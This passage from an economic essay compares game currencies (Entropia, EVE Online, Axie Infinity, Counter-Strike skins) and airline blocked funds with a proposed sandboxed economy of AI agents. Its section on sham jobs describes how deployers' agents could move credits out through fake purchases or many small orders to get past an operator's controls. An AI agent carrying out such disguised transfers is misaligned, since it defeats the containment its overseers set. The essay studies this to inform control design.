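Entropia Universe, a virtual world run by the Swedish company MindArk, offers something closer to true redemption. Ten units of its currency, PED, always equal one US dollar, and MindArk itself pays players who withdraw. According to MindArk's 2024 annual report, the withdrawal fee is 1 percent and the minimum withdrawal is 1,000 PED, or $100. A $100 withdrawal therefore costs $1 in fees, compared with $5 in Second Life.

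Because the exchange rate is fixed, MindArk must find the dollars however many players want to cash out. It can do this because players never withdraw most of the money they deposit. According to MindArk's *Metrics of A Virtual World with Boundless Opportunities*, players have deposited $242 million since the launch and withdrawn $64 million, or about 26 cents for each dollar paid in. Much of the rest has gone to MindArk, which earns money when players' equipment wears out, when they trade at auction and when they buy virtual property from it. These are MindArk's own promotional figures, but they show how a peg can last. In an April 2026 notice, MindArk claimed that the PED had operated without interruption for more than 22 years, though it also proposed taking its poorly traded shares off the stock market.

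The comparison with an agent economy is weakest here. Entropia's players, as a group, pay for entertainment and get some of the money back. Deployers want a profit, and as a group they can make one only if outsiders pay in, such as a hospital that buys cleaned data with dollars. Without such customers, a fixed rate would lack the support that Entropia gets from its players' net spending, and the sandbox would look more like Axie Infinity, a game in which many players came to earn.

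### Gates that only let money in

EVE Online's operator, CCP Games, chose to let players bring money in but not take it out. In November 2008 it introduced the Pilot's License Extension, or PLEX, which was originally worth 30 days of playing time. A player with spare cash buys game time from CCP, converts it into PLEX and sells it to another player for ISK, the game's currency. The buyer uses the PLEX to keep playing without paying a subscription. Engadget (2011) explained that the ISK in this trade comes from people playing normally, and that players who buy it this way don't risk a ban.

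CCP wanted to take customers away from illicit ISK sellers, and the price of PLEX limits what those sellers can charge. If a PLEX costs $20 and sells for 800 million ISK, a player can buy a billion ISK legally for $25, so an illicit seller has to charge less than that. If the price of a PLEX rises to a billion ISK, the limit falls to $20. The Nosy Gamer's *CCP's War on Illicit RMT* (2014) argued that CCP could lower the limit by giving players more reasons to buy and use PLEX, until the illicit trade was no longer profitable.

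The results were mixed. Engadget's *EVE Evolved* (2010) called PLEX a "fairly effective countermeasure", but CCP was still announcing crackdowns in April 2012, in CCP Sreegs's *Team Security RMT Update*. Two years later, more than five years after PLEX arrived, The Nosy Gamer still found 18 black-market sellers, with a median price of $23.92 for a billion ISK. The blog took the rise from $22 in October 2012 as a sign that enforcement was making illicit ISK scarcer. Blizzard's auction house, which let players take money out, seems to have done more damage to its grey market, although that judgement comes from Blizzard's own former director.

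Blizzard later adopted a one-way gate in its older game World of Warcraft. One player buys a World of Warcraft Token with money and sells it to another player for game gold, and the second player can exchange it for playing time.

Gates like these do little for a player who has a fortune in ISK and wants dollars. The unofficial price of ISK falls, which makes the exit discount larger. But the player can now use ISK to pay a real bill, the subscription, which raises the currency's value inside the game, at least for the first few billion ISK.

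A sandbox could use the same design for computing. A firm that wanted credits would buy a computing voucher with dollars and sell it for credits inside the sandbox. The data-cleaning firm could buy the voucher and use it to pay its $3,000 monthly model bill. The incoming firm would supply the dollars, so the operator wouldn't have to. But if a $3,000 voucher sold for 3,000 credits, the data-cleaning firm would still accumulate 2,000 credits a month that it could not withdraw. The scheme would also need a steady supply of firms wanting to buy credits, and it would not suit a sandbox meant to keep users' budgets equal.

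### Why one closed and the others lasted

Hight's explanation for the Diablo III closure suggests a test: whether selling things for money defeats the economy's purpose. Diablo III is meant to let people enjoy hunting for equipment, and a player who has bought the best equipment has little left to hunt for. Making and selling things is a large part of what people come to Second Life to do, and payouts encourage it. MindArk advertises its real-cash economy as an attraction. EVE is a harder case, because buying ISK also lets a player skip work. But buying an expensive ship doesn't end the contest, because the pilot still has to protect it from other players, who may blow it up.

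Another explanation is how the operators make money. Linden Lab and MindArk get their income largely from what residents spend and trade, while Blizzard sold Diablo III as a game and could give up the auction fees without losing its main business. Four games are too few to tell how much each explanation contributes. Wilson's view of the gold auction house also suggests that the purpose test should cover any easy trade, whether or not it involves cash.

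In a sandboxed agent economy, the result of the test differs for deployers and operators. Withdrawals do not spoil the work, since a hospital gets the same clean records whether its supplier holds credits or dollars, so a deployer could fairly cite Second Life when it asks for an exchange. But an operator that built the sandbox for containment would see the request as more like Diablo III.

An operator that allowed cash-outs and later regretted it would also find them harder to end than Blizzard did. Helgeson wrote that fans had never been happy with the auction house, and after it closed they could still use their swords and gold in the game they had bought. The data-cleaning firm, however, would have planned its payroll around the exchange. If the operator closed it, the firm would be left holding credits that it values at 70 cents each, so it would have a strong reason to fight the decision.

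## What happens when most participants come to withdraw money?

Second Life and Entropia Universe could pay the players who cashed out because many others were spending money for fun. In 2021 another game, Axie Infinity, drew more than a million players a day, and most of them came to earn money. Within a year its developer was warning of economic collapse. An agent economy would resemble Axie more than the older games, because deployers would also come to earn money.

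### Earning money from Axies

Axie Infinity, made by the Vietnamese studio Sky Mavis, is a game in which players battle with cartoon pets called Axies. Each Axie is a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique digital item that its owner holds on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. A player needs three Axies to battle. Winners earn Smooth Love Potion (SLP), a token they can sell for ordinary money on a cryptocurrency exchange.

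The main use for SLP inside the game was breeding. The owner of two Axies could produce a third by destroying ("burning") some SLP and paying a fee in a second token, AXS, and could then sell the new Axie to someone who needed a team. Lai, Fan and Cai found in *Quantitative Analysis of Play-to-Earn Blockchain Games* that breeding fees brought in more revenue than the game's 4.25 percent charge on sales. The game's income therefore depended mainly on demand for new Axies, which came largely from new players.

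Sky Mavis promoted the model as "play-to-earn". Anyone could sell SLP on an open exchange, which meant it was not closed credit. But Sky Mavis did not redeem SLP, so a player who wanted money had to find a buyer.

### The rise and fall

Axie's revenue rose from about $670,000 in April 2021 to $12.2 million in June and $79 million in the first 18 days of July, according to the newsletter Not Boring. Stone, Doucet and colleagues (2021) cite an estimate that the game accounted for about 90 percent of trading in blockchain games that summer. Fortune (2023) reported that, at the peak, players in some countries could earn as much as in a minimum-wage job.

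Daily users reached 2.7 million in October 2021 and had fallen below 1 million by May 2022, according to Ryan in *Why Blockchain Games Keep Flopping; Inside SBF's Crypto Empire*. Using blockchain records, Lai and colleagues found a lower peak of about 1.35 million in November. Both counts can be right. Players could claim their SLP only every 15 days, so a day's battles might not appear on the blockchain.

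On 4 February 2022 Sky Mavis said that without drastic action the economy risked "total and permanent economic collapse". Players were creating four times as many SLP a day as breeders were burning, according to SPIN.ph's *SLP earnings in Axie Infinity will 'sunset' to zero in adventure mode* (2022). Three-quarters of the new tokens therefore added to the stock that players held or wanted to sell. SLP also had no supply cap (FXStreet, 2022).

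Sky Mavis stopped paying SLP for battles against the computer and for the daily quest. This reduced issuance to around 45 million SLP a day, according to BitPinas' *Why Axie Infinity is Removing Rewards in Adventure and Daily Quest*. But the price did not recover, and by May 2023 SLP was worth 99 percent less than at its May 2021 high, Fortune reported.

A theft worsened a decline that had already begun. The Ronin bridge held players' cryptocurrency on Ethereum, a much larger blockchain, while they used matching tokens on Ronin, the game's own network. On 23 March 2022, nearly seven weeks after Sky Mavis had warned of collapse, hackers stole about $620 million from the bridge. Sky Mavis took six days to notice. One of its founders later blamed the frantic pace of growth for sloppy security, according to Fortune (2022).

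### Where the money came from

The price of a token like SLP depends on how much money buyers spend and how many tokens players sell. If players sell 10 million tokens a day and buyers spend $1 million a day, the average price is 10 cents. If spending halves while players earn and sell as many tokens as before, the price falls to 5 cents and players make half as much money for the same work.

The price can fall even if newcomers keep arriving at the same rate. Suppose 100,000 players each earn and sell 100 tokens a day. Another 5,000 people join daily, and each buys creatures, which leads breeders to spend $200 on tokens. That provides the $1 million of buying, so the price is 10 cents and each player makes $10 a day. But the newcomers start earning too. After 20 days, if nobody has left, 200,000 players are selling 20 million tokens a day, and the price is 5 cents.

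It would stay at 10 cents only if the number of newcomers grew as fast as the number of players, by 5 percent a day. After 100 days, the game would need more than 650,000 new players a day. Axie gained 382,642 on its best day, according to Lai and colleagues.

These numbers are invented, but the real game followed a similar course. Typical earnings from Axie had fallen below the Philippine minimum wage by September 2021, at least a month before the number of players peaked.

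In practice, some players leave when their pay falls, which slows the fall in the token's price. Suppose newcomers stop arriving and the only buyers left are people who enjoy breeding, who spend $100,000 a day. The 10 million tokens earned each day would then sell for 1 cent each. If three quarters of the earners gave up, the remaining 2.5 million tokens a day would sell for 4 cents each.

An operator that had promised to redeem every token at 10 cents would not get this relief, because a fixed price gives earners no reason to stop. If they redeemed 10 million tokens a day and only $500,000 of new money came in, the operator would have to find another $500,000 a day. A reserve of $30 million would last 60 days.

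Whether or not the price floats, participants as a group can withdraw only what somebody has paid in, less the operator's fees. If one player puts in $600 and takes out $700, the extra $100 has to come from someone else. It might come from a later player or a speculator, but they also hope to take out more than they put in, so their money only postpones the shortfall. People who pay to enjoy the game and outside customers who pay for an agent's work do not expect their money back. Withdrawals can continue indefinitely only if people like these keep paying.

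*Gaming and Blockchain* (2024) suggests that a game may not be able to charge people to enter and also pay them to play without resembling a Ponzi scheme, in which the organiser pays earlier investors with later investors' money. That seems too strong, since Entropia's players have deposited almost four times what they have withdrawn. In late 2021, while the market was still booming, Stone and colleagues took the more moderate view that blockchain games would last only if they attracted users who were not mainly after financial returns.

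Another proposal, from a game designer quoted in *Blockchain Gaming*, is that revenue should come mainly from activity among existing players. This would make a game less dependent on newcomers only if some existing players were spending for enjoyment, because trade among players who are all trying to make a profit moves money around without adding any.

Axie seems to have had too few people who paid for enjoyment. *Dressed to Gamble* (2024) describes a survey in which players tended to have little interest in the game for its own sake, and daily earning quotas caused them a lot of stress. Lai and colleagues also found that changes to the economy affected the number of players much more than changes to the battles did.

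The operator of a sandbox could make a similar check by working out what credits would sell for if no new deployers joined. Suppose deployers sell 1 million credits a day for $1 million, with outside customers paying $400,000 and new deployers paying the rest. Without the new deployers, a credit would sell for 40 cents. At that price, the data-cleaning firm's 5,000 credits a month would bring in $2,000, less than its $3,000 model bill.

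### Guilds and scholars

Many people who wanted to earn from Axie could not afford three Axies, which cost several hundred dollars at the peak, so owners began to lend spare teams under arrangements called scholarships. The owner set up a new wallet, put three Axies in it and let a "scholar" play with them. The owner kept the private key, the secret code that authorises transfers, so the scholar could win SLP but could not withdraw it or sell the Axies. The owner claimed the SLP and paid the scholar a share.

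Yield Guild Games (YGG) turned this into a business. Naavik's *Yield Guild Games* describes how it raised money from investors, bought Axies and lent them to scholars, many of them in the Philippines, where the pandemic had put people out of work. Local managers recruited and trained the scholars for a share of their earnings, according to the venture capital firm a16z (2021), which announced a $4.6 million funding round for the guild. Decentralised.co compares the contract to an income-sharing agreement, in which a coding school trains a student in return for a cut of later wages. YGG also automated much of the lending and revenue sharing with chat bots and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), according to the rating group PrimeRating.

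According to the trade site Crypto News Navigator, scholars commonly receive 50 to 70 percent of the earnings, managers 20 to 30 percent and the guild 10 to 20 percent. The site also reports that managers generally exclude scholars who miss a minimum income for two to four weeks. Under a 70/20/10 contract, if a scholar earned 3,000 SLP in a month at 10 cents each, the scholar would receive $210, the manager $60 and the guild $30. If the price fell to 1 cent, the percentages would stay the same, but the payments would fall to $21, $6 and $3.

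The guilds are the closest parallel to deployers in any of these games. Like a deployer, a guild paid for the productive asset, controlled the account and took a share of the gains from someone else's work. Its investors wanted a return, so the guild needed the tokens to be worth money outside the game.

Deployers differ from guilds mainly in their costs. A guild paid scholars a share of the tokens, so its wage bill fell along with the token price. A deployer keeps everything its agent earns but owes its model provider a fixed amount in dollars. If the price of credits halved, a guild on a 70/20/10 contract would still receive its 10 percent, while the data-cleaning firm would run at a loss. A deployer might therefore stop work sooner than a guild, and it could switch off a thousand agents in minutes.

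Deployers could also expand much faster than guilds, because they only have to copy an agent, while a guild had to find a person for every account. Axie limited how much SLP each account could earn in a day from battles against the computer, but an owner with a thousand accounts could earn a thousand times the limit. *Decoupling Speculation from Merit* (2026) therefore calls the scholarship model a human-powered Sybil attack, in which one person uses many accounts to get around limits intended for individuals. It blames this for an uncontrollable increase in SLP and proposes tying accounts to people's biometric data. Limits on earnings in a sandbox would have to apply to each owner rather than each agent, which the identity rule in *Distributional AGI Safety* would make possible.

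Guilds also supported prices during the boom by buying Axies with investors' money. YGG raised $12.5 million in 30 seconds by selling its own tokens, according to Stone and colleagues. Venture capital could likewise make demand in an agent economy look healthier than it was, because the investors would eventually want their money back with a profit.

### Who gained and who lost

A small group controlled most of the Axies. Lai and colleagues sorted 9.4 million wallet addresses by their activity between April 2021 and January 2022. About 0.5 percent of the addresses did most of the breeding, trading and lending. Almost everyone else either collected SLP or barely played. The 410 most active breeders produced an average of 2,187 Axies each, or about 900,000 in total.

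Lai and colleagues conclude that about 99 percent of addresses were using borrowed Axies. That estimate may be too high, because they inferred it from how rarely these addresses transferred Axies, and someone who bought one team and kept it would also make few transfers.

Few players of such games made a profit. *NFT Games* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied NFT trades in 12 games and concluded that players in nine of them lost money on average, while developers took most of the profit when they first sold each item. Its figure for Axie players, an average profit of $197 a trade, is hard to accept. The study counts the first sale of every Axie as the developer's, although players bred and sold Axies themselves. Its averages for first sales and for all sales also imply that later sales brought in only about $9 each, far too little for such a profit.

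The same study gives an average Axie price of $203, a reward of 5 SLP for beating another player and a value of about 2.7 cents per SLP. At those prices, a player who bought a team of three Axies for about $610 would need about 4,500 wins to earn the money back. The averages combine good and bad periods, so few players faced these exact terms. But someone who bought near the peak was relying heavily on reselling the Axies, and by March 2022 the cheapest Axies cost around $20.

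Scholars lost income, and some had relied on the game for most of it. They had not bought Axies, so they could not lose money on them. People who sold early did best, and *ServerFi* (2024) warns that such speculators can push the price down for ordinary players when they leave.

### Was the token badly designed?

A defender of cash-outs could argue, with good evidence, that Axie collapsed because Sky Mavis designed its token, SLP, badly. The game issued four times as much SLP as breeding used up, the supply had no cap, and owners could multiply their daily allowances by opening more accounts. A game with the same exchange but tighter control of its token might have avoided such a steep fall.

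But reducing the supply of tokens does not add dollars. In the earlier example, buyers spend $1 million a day on 10 million tokens. If the operator halves the rewards, players sell 5 million tokens at 20 cents and still receive $1 million. Better design can steady the price, change who gets the money and keep out bots, but it increases the total players can withdraw only if it persuades someone to spend more.

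Axie's later history fits this view. BitPinas' *Sky Mavis Halts SLP Rewards in Axie Origins to Curb Bot Farming* reports that players burned 250 million more SLP than they earned in 2025. Yet Sky Mavis found the year "too quiet" and was still talking about restoring the economy, according to a post by Axie Infinity (2026). This is not a clean test, because the bridge theft and the wider fall in cryptocurrency prices had also driven people away.

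StepN, an app that rewards people for walking and running, is a second example. It became popular in 2022, and its users earned tokens through digital sneakers. *Decoupling Speculation from Merit* lists it among the failures and blames its design. But people could get the benefits of walking and running for free, so the main reason to buy a digital sneaker was to earn from it, and each new sneaker needed a buyer with the same hope.

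StepN therefore fits the explanation based on money coming in, but it doesn't rule out the one based on token design, because the app may have had both problems. The World Economic Forum's *Blockchain gaming under the microscope part 2* (2022) describes a steep rise and an equally steep fall in many play-to-earn games. These games are not independent tests, because they all went through the same cryptocurrency crash.

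Sky Mavis has since made it harder to cash out. On 7 January 2026 it stopped awarding SLP in the ranked battles of Axie Infinity: Origins, a newer version of the game. Two weeks later it replaced AXS rewards with bonded AXS, or bAXS, which players cannot transfer to one another. DL News' *Axie Infinity token jumps 123% as game devs push major rewards change* reports that AXS more than doubled in price around the time of the change. The rise suggests investors welcomed a rule that would lead players to sell less.

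Players can spend bAXS at full value on breeding and other in-game activities. To convert it into ordinary AXS, which can be sold, they pay a fee that depends on their Axie Score, a measure of reputation. In effect, the operator decides how much each holder loses by cashing out. Sky Mavis co-founder Jeff Zirlin said that scholars would have to "graduate" into collectors to get the best rates, and that the scholarship system must "evolve or die", according to Axie Infinity. These rules would hurt the business of a guild that had bought Axies when players could sell their rewards freely.

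Players may be able to avoid the fee, however. They can use bAXS to breed Axies, which have their own market. If players can sell Axies bred with bAXS, they can take the value out of the game without using the official exchange.

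## Can an operator keep its wallet closed when goods sell for cash elsewhere?

Goods that players can sell may be a leak in Axie, and they have been one in Counter-Strike, a team shooter made by Valve, for at least a decade. Players who sell their Counter-Strike items on Steam, Valve's game store, receive store credit that they cannot withdraw. On other websites, people pay ordinary money for the same items, and one item sold for more than $1 million.

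### Cases, keys and the Steam Wallet

Counter-Strike players collect "skins", decorative weapon finishes that give no advantage in play. Many skins come from cases, sealed boxes that a player opens with a $2.49 key from Valve. According to National Law Review's *New York Targets Valve's Loot Boxes as Illegal Gambling* (2026), one case has a 0.26 percent chance of containing its rarest kind of item, and nearly every player gets something worth pennies. At those odds, a player would on average open about 385 cases and spend about $960 on keys to find one rare item.

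A player who wants a particular skin can buy it from another player on the Steam Community Market. Valve opened the market in 2012, and its launch announcement described it as a way for players to "turn gameplay into funds for new items and games". The buyer pays from a Steam Wallet, and the seller receives wallet credit to spend on games, hardware, keys and more skins. The credit is closed because the seller can't move it to a bank or to another account, according to the Counter-Strike site csdb.gg.

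Steam adds two fees to the amount the seller receives, 5 percent for Steam and 10 percent for Counter-Strike. The seller therefore receives the sale price divided by 1.15, so a skin that sells for $100 adds $86.96 to the seller's wallet. Team Fortress Wiki's *Steam Community Market* describes the same fee arrangement for another Valve game.

Valve also limits wallet balances to $2,000 and item listings to about $1,800, according to csdb.gg. The official market therefore works worst for people with the most valuable items. The owner of a $10,000 knife cannot sell it on Steam for anything near its value, even if they would accept wallet credit, so they can only keep it, swap it or find a buyer elsewhere.

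### How players get cash

Steam also lets players trade items directly, outside the Market. Other sites let players sell items for cash through these trades. A buyer might pay the site $70, and the seller then sends the skin to the buyer's Steam account. Once the skin arrives, the site keeps a fee and pays the seller the rest. Steam records only that the skin moved between accounts, as it would for a gift to a friend.

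Some sites hold the items themselves. Tech Edition's *New York attorney general accuses Valve of promoting illegal gambling* reports that Valve once told the Danish Gambling Authority that outside sites break its terms by creating "sock puppet" accounts to exchange items for money. Such accounts handle many one-way trades, which should make them fairly easy to spot. A site that only introduces buyers to sellers leaves less evidence.

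If Valve ended trading between accounts, players could still get some cash out of the wallet. An investigator for New York's attorney general sold a Counter-Strike knife on the Market, spent the credit on a Steam Deck, Valve's handheld games machine, and sold that to an electronics shop for $180. PC Gamer's *The New York Attorney General's Office has flipped at least one Counter-Strike* assumes the Deck cost at least $549. If so, the investigator got back about 33 cents for each dollar of credit, an exit discount of 67 percent. A private buyer would probably have paid more than the shop did. The same method works for any closed credit that can buy something with resale value.

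### Reading the exit discount from prices

Comparing prices in the two markets helps estimate what wallet credit is worth to sellers. Suppose a skin sells for $100 on Steam and $70 on an outside site that charges the seller 5 percent. After fees, the seller can have $86.96 in credit or $66.50 in cash. The prices are illustrative, but the 5 percent fee is within the 2.5 to 12 percent range given in *Steam Market vs Third-Party Marketplaces* (2026), a post by Skinbase, a company in the skin trade.

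Let P be the Steam price, f the Steam fee as a share of what the seller receives, and C the cash from the outside site after its own fee. A sale on Steam gives the seller P/(1 + f) in credit, and each dollar of that credit is worth v. A seller who chooses the cash must therefore value a wallet dollar at no more than

C(1 + f)/P

With these prices, the limit is 66.50 × 1.15/100, or about 0.76. A player who takes the cash accepts an exit discount of about 24 percent, and one who sells the same skin on Steam probably values a wallet dollar at 76 cents or more. If researchers knew how many sellers chose each market at different prices, they could work out how v varies among sellers, but nobody has comparable data for agent credits.

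The outside sale also carries a risk of fraud or a locked account. If the seller expects to lose everything one time in 20, the cash is worth about $63.18 to them, and choosing the outside sale implies that they value a wallet dollar at no more than 73 cents. The same risk makes it harder to infer how Steam sellers value credit, because some may value it at less than 76 cents but distrust outside sites. The method can't be used for a $10,000 knife, which has no Steam price to compare.

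Cash also flows the other way, into wallet credit. Someone who wants to buy games can pay $70 for the skin outside Steam and sell it on Steam for $86.96 in credit, which comes to about 80 cents per dollar of credit. If the outside price fell to $50, the credit would cost 57 cents on the dollar, so more people would buy skins, and their demand would limit the fall. Skins therefore provide an unofficial exchange rate between wallet credit and money, though Valve has never offered one.

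Valve could draw some sellers back by cutting its fees. If it dropped the 10 percent Counter-Strike fee and kept the other 5 percent, the $100 sale would leave $95.24 in the wallet, and only sellers who valued a wallet dollar below 70 cents would prefer $66.50 in cash. In November 2026, Valve began letting game developers set their own percentage and a maximum fee per sale. But even with no fee, a seller who values wallet credit at 60 cents on the dollar would take the cash.

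### Valve's countermeasures

Gambling prompted Valve's first campaign against outside sites. Players were betting skins on professional matches, and the skins served as casino chips because players could easily sell them for money. Fortune (2016) cites an estimate that this betting was worth as much as $2.3 billion. Valve moved to shut down the gambling sites around that time, but Jacobs writes in *New York sues Valve, arguing loot boxes cross the line into gambling* that the effort did little to dismantle the wider grey market. Another site could replace one that closed, because players could still transfer items.

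Valve later changed the transfers themselves by adding a trade cooldown, which makes players wait before passing on an item they have received, and trade reversal, which lets them undo a recent trade. Valve says both features discourage gambling sites and protect users from fraud, according to PC Gamer's *Valve comes out swinging against New York lawsuit with rare public statement*.

A cooldown should hurt a casino much more than a shop, because a casino needs the same skins to move from loser to winner many times a day, whereas a cash sale takes one transfer. Trade reversal is a separate problem for the shop, since a dishonest seller could collect the cash and then take the skin back. The shop can deal with this by holding the payment until the trade is final, which means honest sellers still get their money but wait longer for it.

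In October 2019 Valve went further and stopped players from transferring keys. Keys had worked as a currency across the whole Steam market and were its most liquid asset, according to Rondina's *CSGO keys no longer tradable, sellable after latest update* (2019). They suited this role because they were interchangeable and Valve sold them at a known price. But criminals could launder stolen money by buying keys and trading them for other items. Valve believed that nearly all keys that were bought and then traded or sold came from fraud, according to Engadget's *Fraud forces Valve to kill ‘CS:GO’ loot box key trading* (2019).

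PCGamesN's *"Nearly all" CS:GO key purchases are related to money laundering* reported that, from then on, a new key could not leave the account that bought it, although players could still trade the keys they already had. This closed one laundering route but left a similar one open. PC Gamer's report on the New York investigator notes that a thief could launder money by buying a valuable knife with a stolen card.

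Valve could bind keys to an account with little effect on ordinary players, because a bound key opens a case just as well. A bound skin would be worth less to its owner, who might want to swap it later. An agent-economy operator would face a similar choice. If it made computing vouchers usable only by the firm that bought them, the firm could still exchange them for computing but could no longer sell them for credits, as firms would in a sandbox modelled on EVE Online's game-time trade.

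Valve says it has also locked more than a million accounts that third parties were misusing for gambling, fraud and theft. PC Gamer points out that Valve does not say over what period it locked them, that the total may include stolen accounts, and that a million is a small share of Steam's users. The figure is therefore little help in judging the risk to someone who sells one skin for cash.

### The 2025 change to trade-ups

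A trade-up contract lets a player exchange several skins of one grade for a single better item. In late October 2025, Valve began letting players exchange five Covert-grade skins for a knife or a pair of gloves, which had been much scarcer. Players made so many that cheaper knives and gloves fell to their lowest monthly prices on Steam in seven years, according to Protos' *CS2 item market cap falls by almost half in a year*.

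Protos gives estimates of $8.7 billion to $10.4 billion for the peak value of all Counter-Strike items that October. About a year later, the total had fallen by between 44 and 49 percent, depending on the method. The trade-up change can't account for the whole drop, because Valve also released 22 new glove finishes in March 2026 and widened the contracts again in May, and the average number of people playing at once fell from 1 million in February to about 800,000 in October. Estimates of this kind multiply recent prices by the number of items, but the owners could never have sold everything at those prices.

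Several outside sites closed during the slump. SkinBid entered bankruptcy in November 2025, and in May 2026 GamerPay shut down and BitSkins announced that it would close. Protos blames tighter rules and operating struggles as well as the market. Even so, Valve seems able to hurt outside traders more by making items common than by acting against them directly.

A closed currency does not always contain losses. The wallet stayed closed throughout, but people who had bought knives on outside sites lost ordinary money because of a rule change inside a game. They were exposed because they owned goods whose value depended on the game. A change to a sandbox's rules could likewise hurt outsiders who held software or data whose value depended on the sandbox.

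The episode also made collectors wary of Valve. Protos reports that they now set prices knowing that Valve can change an item's scarcity at any time. The same fear of rule changes would make deployers reluctant to hold large balances.

### The closed wallet in court

On 25 February 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Valve for promoting illegal gambling through its loot boxes. Gambling laws generally apply only when there is a payment, an element of chance and a prize. According to *New York and Washington Take On the Final Boss of Loot Boxes*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, an item may not count as a prize if the player cannot transfer or sell it. The state's case therefore relies on players being able to sell their skins.

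Earlier courts often relied on an operator's own rules to decide that its system was closed. National Law Review describes a series of cases in which judges found no gambling when the operator's terms banned sales for cash and no authorised market existed. One exception was *Kater v. Churchill Downs* (2018), about casino-style games in which players could transfer chips to one another and the operator profited from the transfers. Britain's Gambling Commission also considered whether there was an official way to cash out, according to bit-tech's *Valve blocks CS:GO key resale* (2019).

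Such tests discourage an operator from offering withdrawals, however much its users want them. Valve relies on its closed wallet in a separate class action in Washington state, arguing that players cannot redeem items directly for cash and that the value stays in its own system, according to Mondaq's *Loot Box Litigation Intensifies As Valve Fights Gambling Claims*. The players reply that Valve runs the market, shows prices in dollars and collects a fee on each resale. Law360's *Flauto et al v. Valve Corporation* (2026) reported that a judge merged three such suits in April 2026.

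New York more directly disputes that the system is closed. It alleges that Valve knowingly tolerated and at times supported outside cash markets while publicly saying that they broke its rules. The state wants restitution and triple damages. Valve has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit for good and compares its CS2 cases to baseball cards and Happy Meals, according to 24 Канал's *У Valve назвали "абсурдом" спробу прирівняти кейси CS2 до азартних ігор*.

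Valve also says that the attorney general's office proposed ending players' ability to trade or sell items. Valve refused, and in its public statement it called transferability "a right we believe should not be taken away". Ending transfers would have closed most routes to cash, but it would also have made rare skins much less desirable and given players less reason to buy keys.

### Does Valve gain from the outside trade?

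Valve loses a fee whenever a player sells an item outside Steam. On a $100 sale, that fee would be $13.04, about the price of five keys. But Valve still earns more overall if the chance of winning something they can sell for cash leads players to buy six more keys for each such sale. This is plausible because, according to Tech Edition, New York alleges that Valve has sold billions of dollars' worth of Counter-Strike keys and earned only tens of millions in market fees.

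There is also some evidence that Valve helped outside sites. Fortune reported in 2016 that a representative of one site had told Bloomberg that Valve employees were in direct contact with it and offered technical support. According to *Loot Boxes in Valve Games Akin to Illegal Gambling*, the Washington plaintiffs say Valve "knowingly facilitates" cash sales by providing the trade codes that outside sites use, and they quote the company as having no fundamental opinion on how else people use their inventories. These claims come from Valve's opponents or from a business that benefits from seeming to have Valve's approval, and no trial has tested them.

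However, Valve has locked accounts, slowed trades and barred gambling businesses from sponsoring tournaments. These measures fit poorly with a plan to protect resale prices, and the trade-up change fits even less well. Valve may still have gained from that change, because being able to trade Covert skins toward a knife gives players a new reason to open cases.

Valve threatened to sue a large Russian "skin changer" service, which then closed, according to PlayGround.ru's *Valve пригрозила судом и закрыла крупный сервис скинчейнджера для Counter-Strike 2*. Skin changers let players see skins on their weapons without owning them, so they compete directly with the keys Valve sells. The case is consistent with the suspicion that Valve protects its sales more eagerly than it enforces its ban on cash trading, but one case cannot show this.

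The evidence better supports the view that Valve knowingly tolerates cash sales than the view that it actively helps them. Its measures mostly target gambling, fraud and theft, and ordinary cash sales seem to get less attention, although its terms forbid them too. Profit could explain this, but Valve could also find it hard to tell a sale from a gift and be reluctant to spoil trading for everyone. The internal communications that New York cites may eventually help show which explanation is right.

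The operator of an agent economy might be tempted in the same way. If deployers can sell credits through an unofficial market, they have more reason to earn them, and more firms join. The operator doesn't have to pay out dollars, as it would if it redeemed the credits itself, and it can truthfully say its own wallet is closed.

### Sham jobs between agents

Closing a currency does not close an economy if people can still transfer goods. In a sandbox, they might not even need goods that hold their value, because agents have to be able to pay each other for services. Suppose another company offers the data-cleaning firm $8,000 by bank transfer for its 10,000 credits. The firm's agent could "buy" a worthless file from the other company's agent for 10,000 credits, and the operator would see only a purchase.

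A price of 10,000 credits would stand out where a typical job costs 40. But the firm could place 250 orders at 40 credits each, and the other agent could return every file unchanged. To catch this, the operator would have to check the work as well as the prices. The rule that links each agent to a legal owner would identify both companies, but the operator couldn't see the dollars move through their banks.

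The comparison with Counter-Strike is weaker in other ways. Many people want the same knife, while a cleaned customer list is useful mainly to the business whose customers are on it. Services are therefore hard to resell, even if they are convenient cover for a disguised payment. Companies also have auditors and contracts, and many would refuse to fake 250 invoices to gain $1,000. Software licences and datasets with many potential buyers are more like skins. A firm could spend its credits on those and resell them outside without faking anything.

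An operator that mainly wants to stop a crash from spreading quickly may not need to block every such route. It could limit how much each owner can pay out each day. At 500 credits a day, the data-cleaning firm would need 20 days to pass on its balance, which would give the operator time to notice a problem. But the limit would also stop an honest firm from placing a 5,000-credit order for work it needed that afternoon.

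## How do firms respond when a government blocks their funds?

Governments have long limited payments out of their countries, and these limits affect many companies. A foreign firm can sell its product lawfully, collect the local currency, and then find that it cannot exchange the money for dollars or send it home. Businesses call this money blocked funds. These firms are a closer comparison to deployers than people selling game items are, because they have finance departments, lawyers and monthly bills, as many deployers would. US companies that kept profits abroad for tax reasons are a different case, because they could have brought the money home at any time by paying the tax.

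### Airlines and their ticket money

An airline often sells tickets in the local currency of the countries it flies to but pays for fuel, aircraft leases and maintenance largely in dollars. The data-cleaning firm also earns one currency and needs another to pay its model bill.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, tracks their blocked funds. IATA (2025) put the total at $1.2 billion at the end of October 2025. By June 2026 it had fallen to $756 million, 98 percent of it in Africa and the Middle East, according to *Africa and Middle East* (Alawadhi, 2026), a briefing by IATA's vice-president for those regions. The table compares these counts with one that IATA (2024) published in June 2024. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a dash means that the country was not on IATA's list of the largest balances.

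| Country | June 2024 | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 411 | 54 | – |
| Bangladesh | 320 | 32 | – |
| Algeria | 286 | 307 | 160 |
| Lebanon | 129 | 138 | 139 |
| Eritrea | 75 | 78 | 78 |
| Zimbabwe | 69 | 67 | 65 |
| Mozambique | – | 91 | 87 |
| Angola | – | 81 | 43 |

Pakistan and Bangladesh released most of the money within a year and a half. Eritrea's balance has hardly moved, and by 2024 airlines had been waiting 116 months. Some money may still be leaving Eritrea despite the steady balance. Airlines may be converting what they earn now, or spending it locally, while the old debt remains unpaid. They may also have cut their flights so far that little new money comes in.

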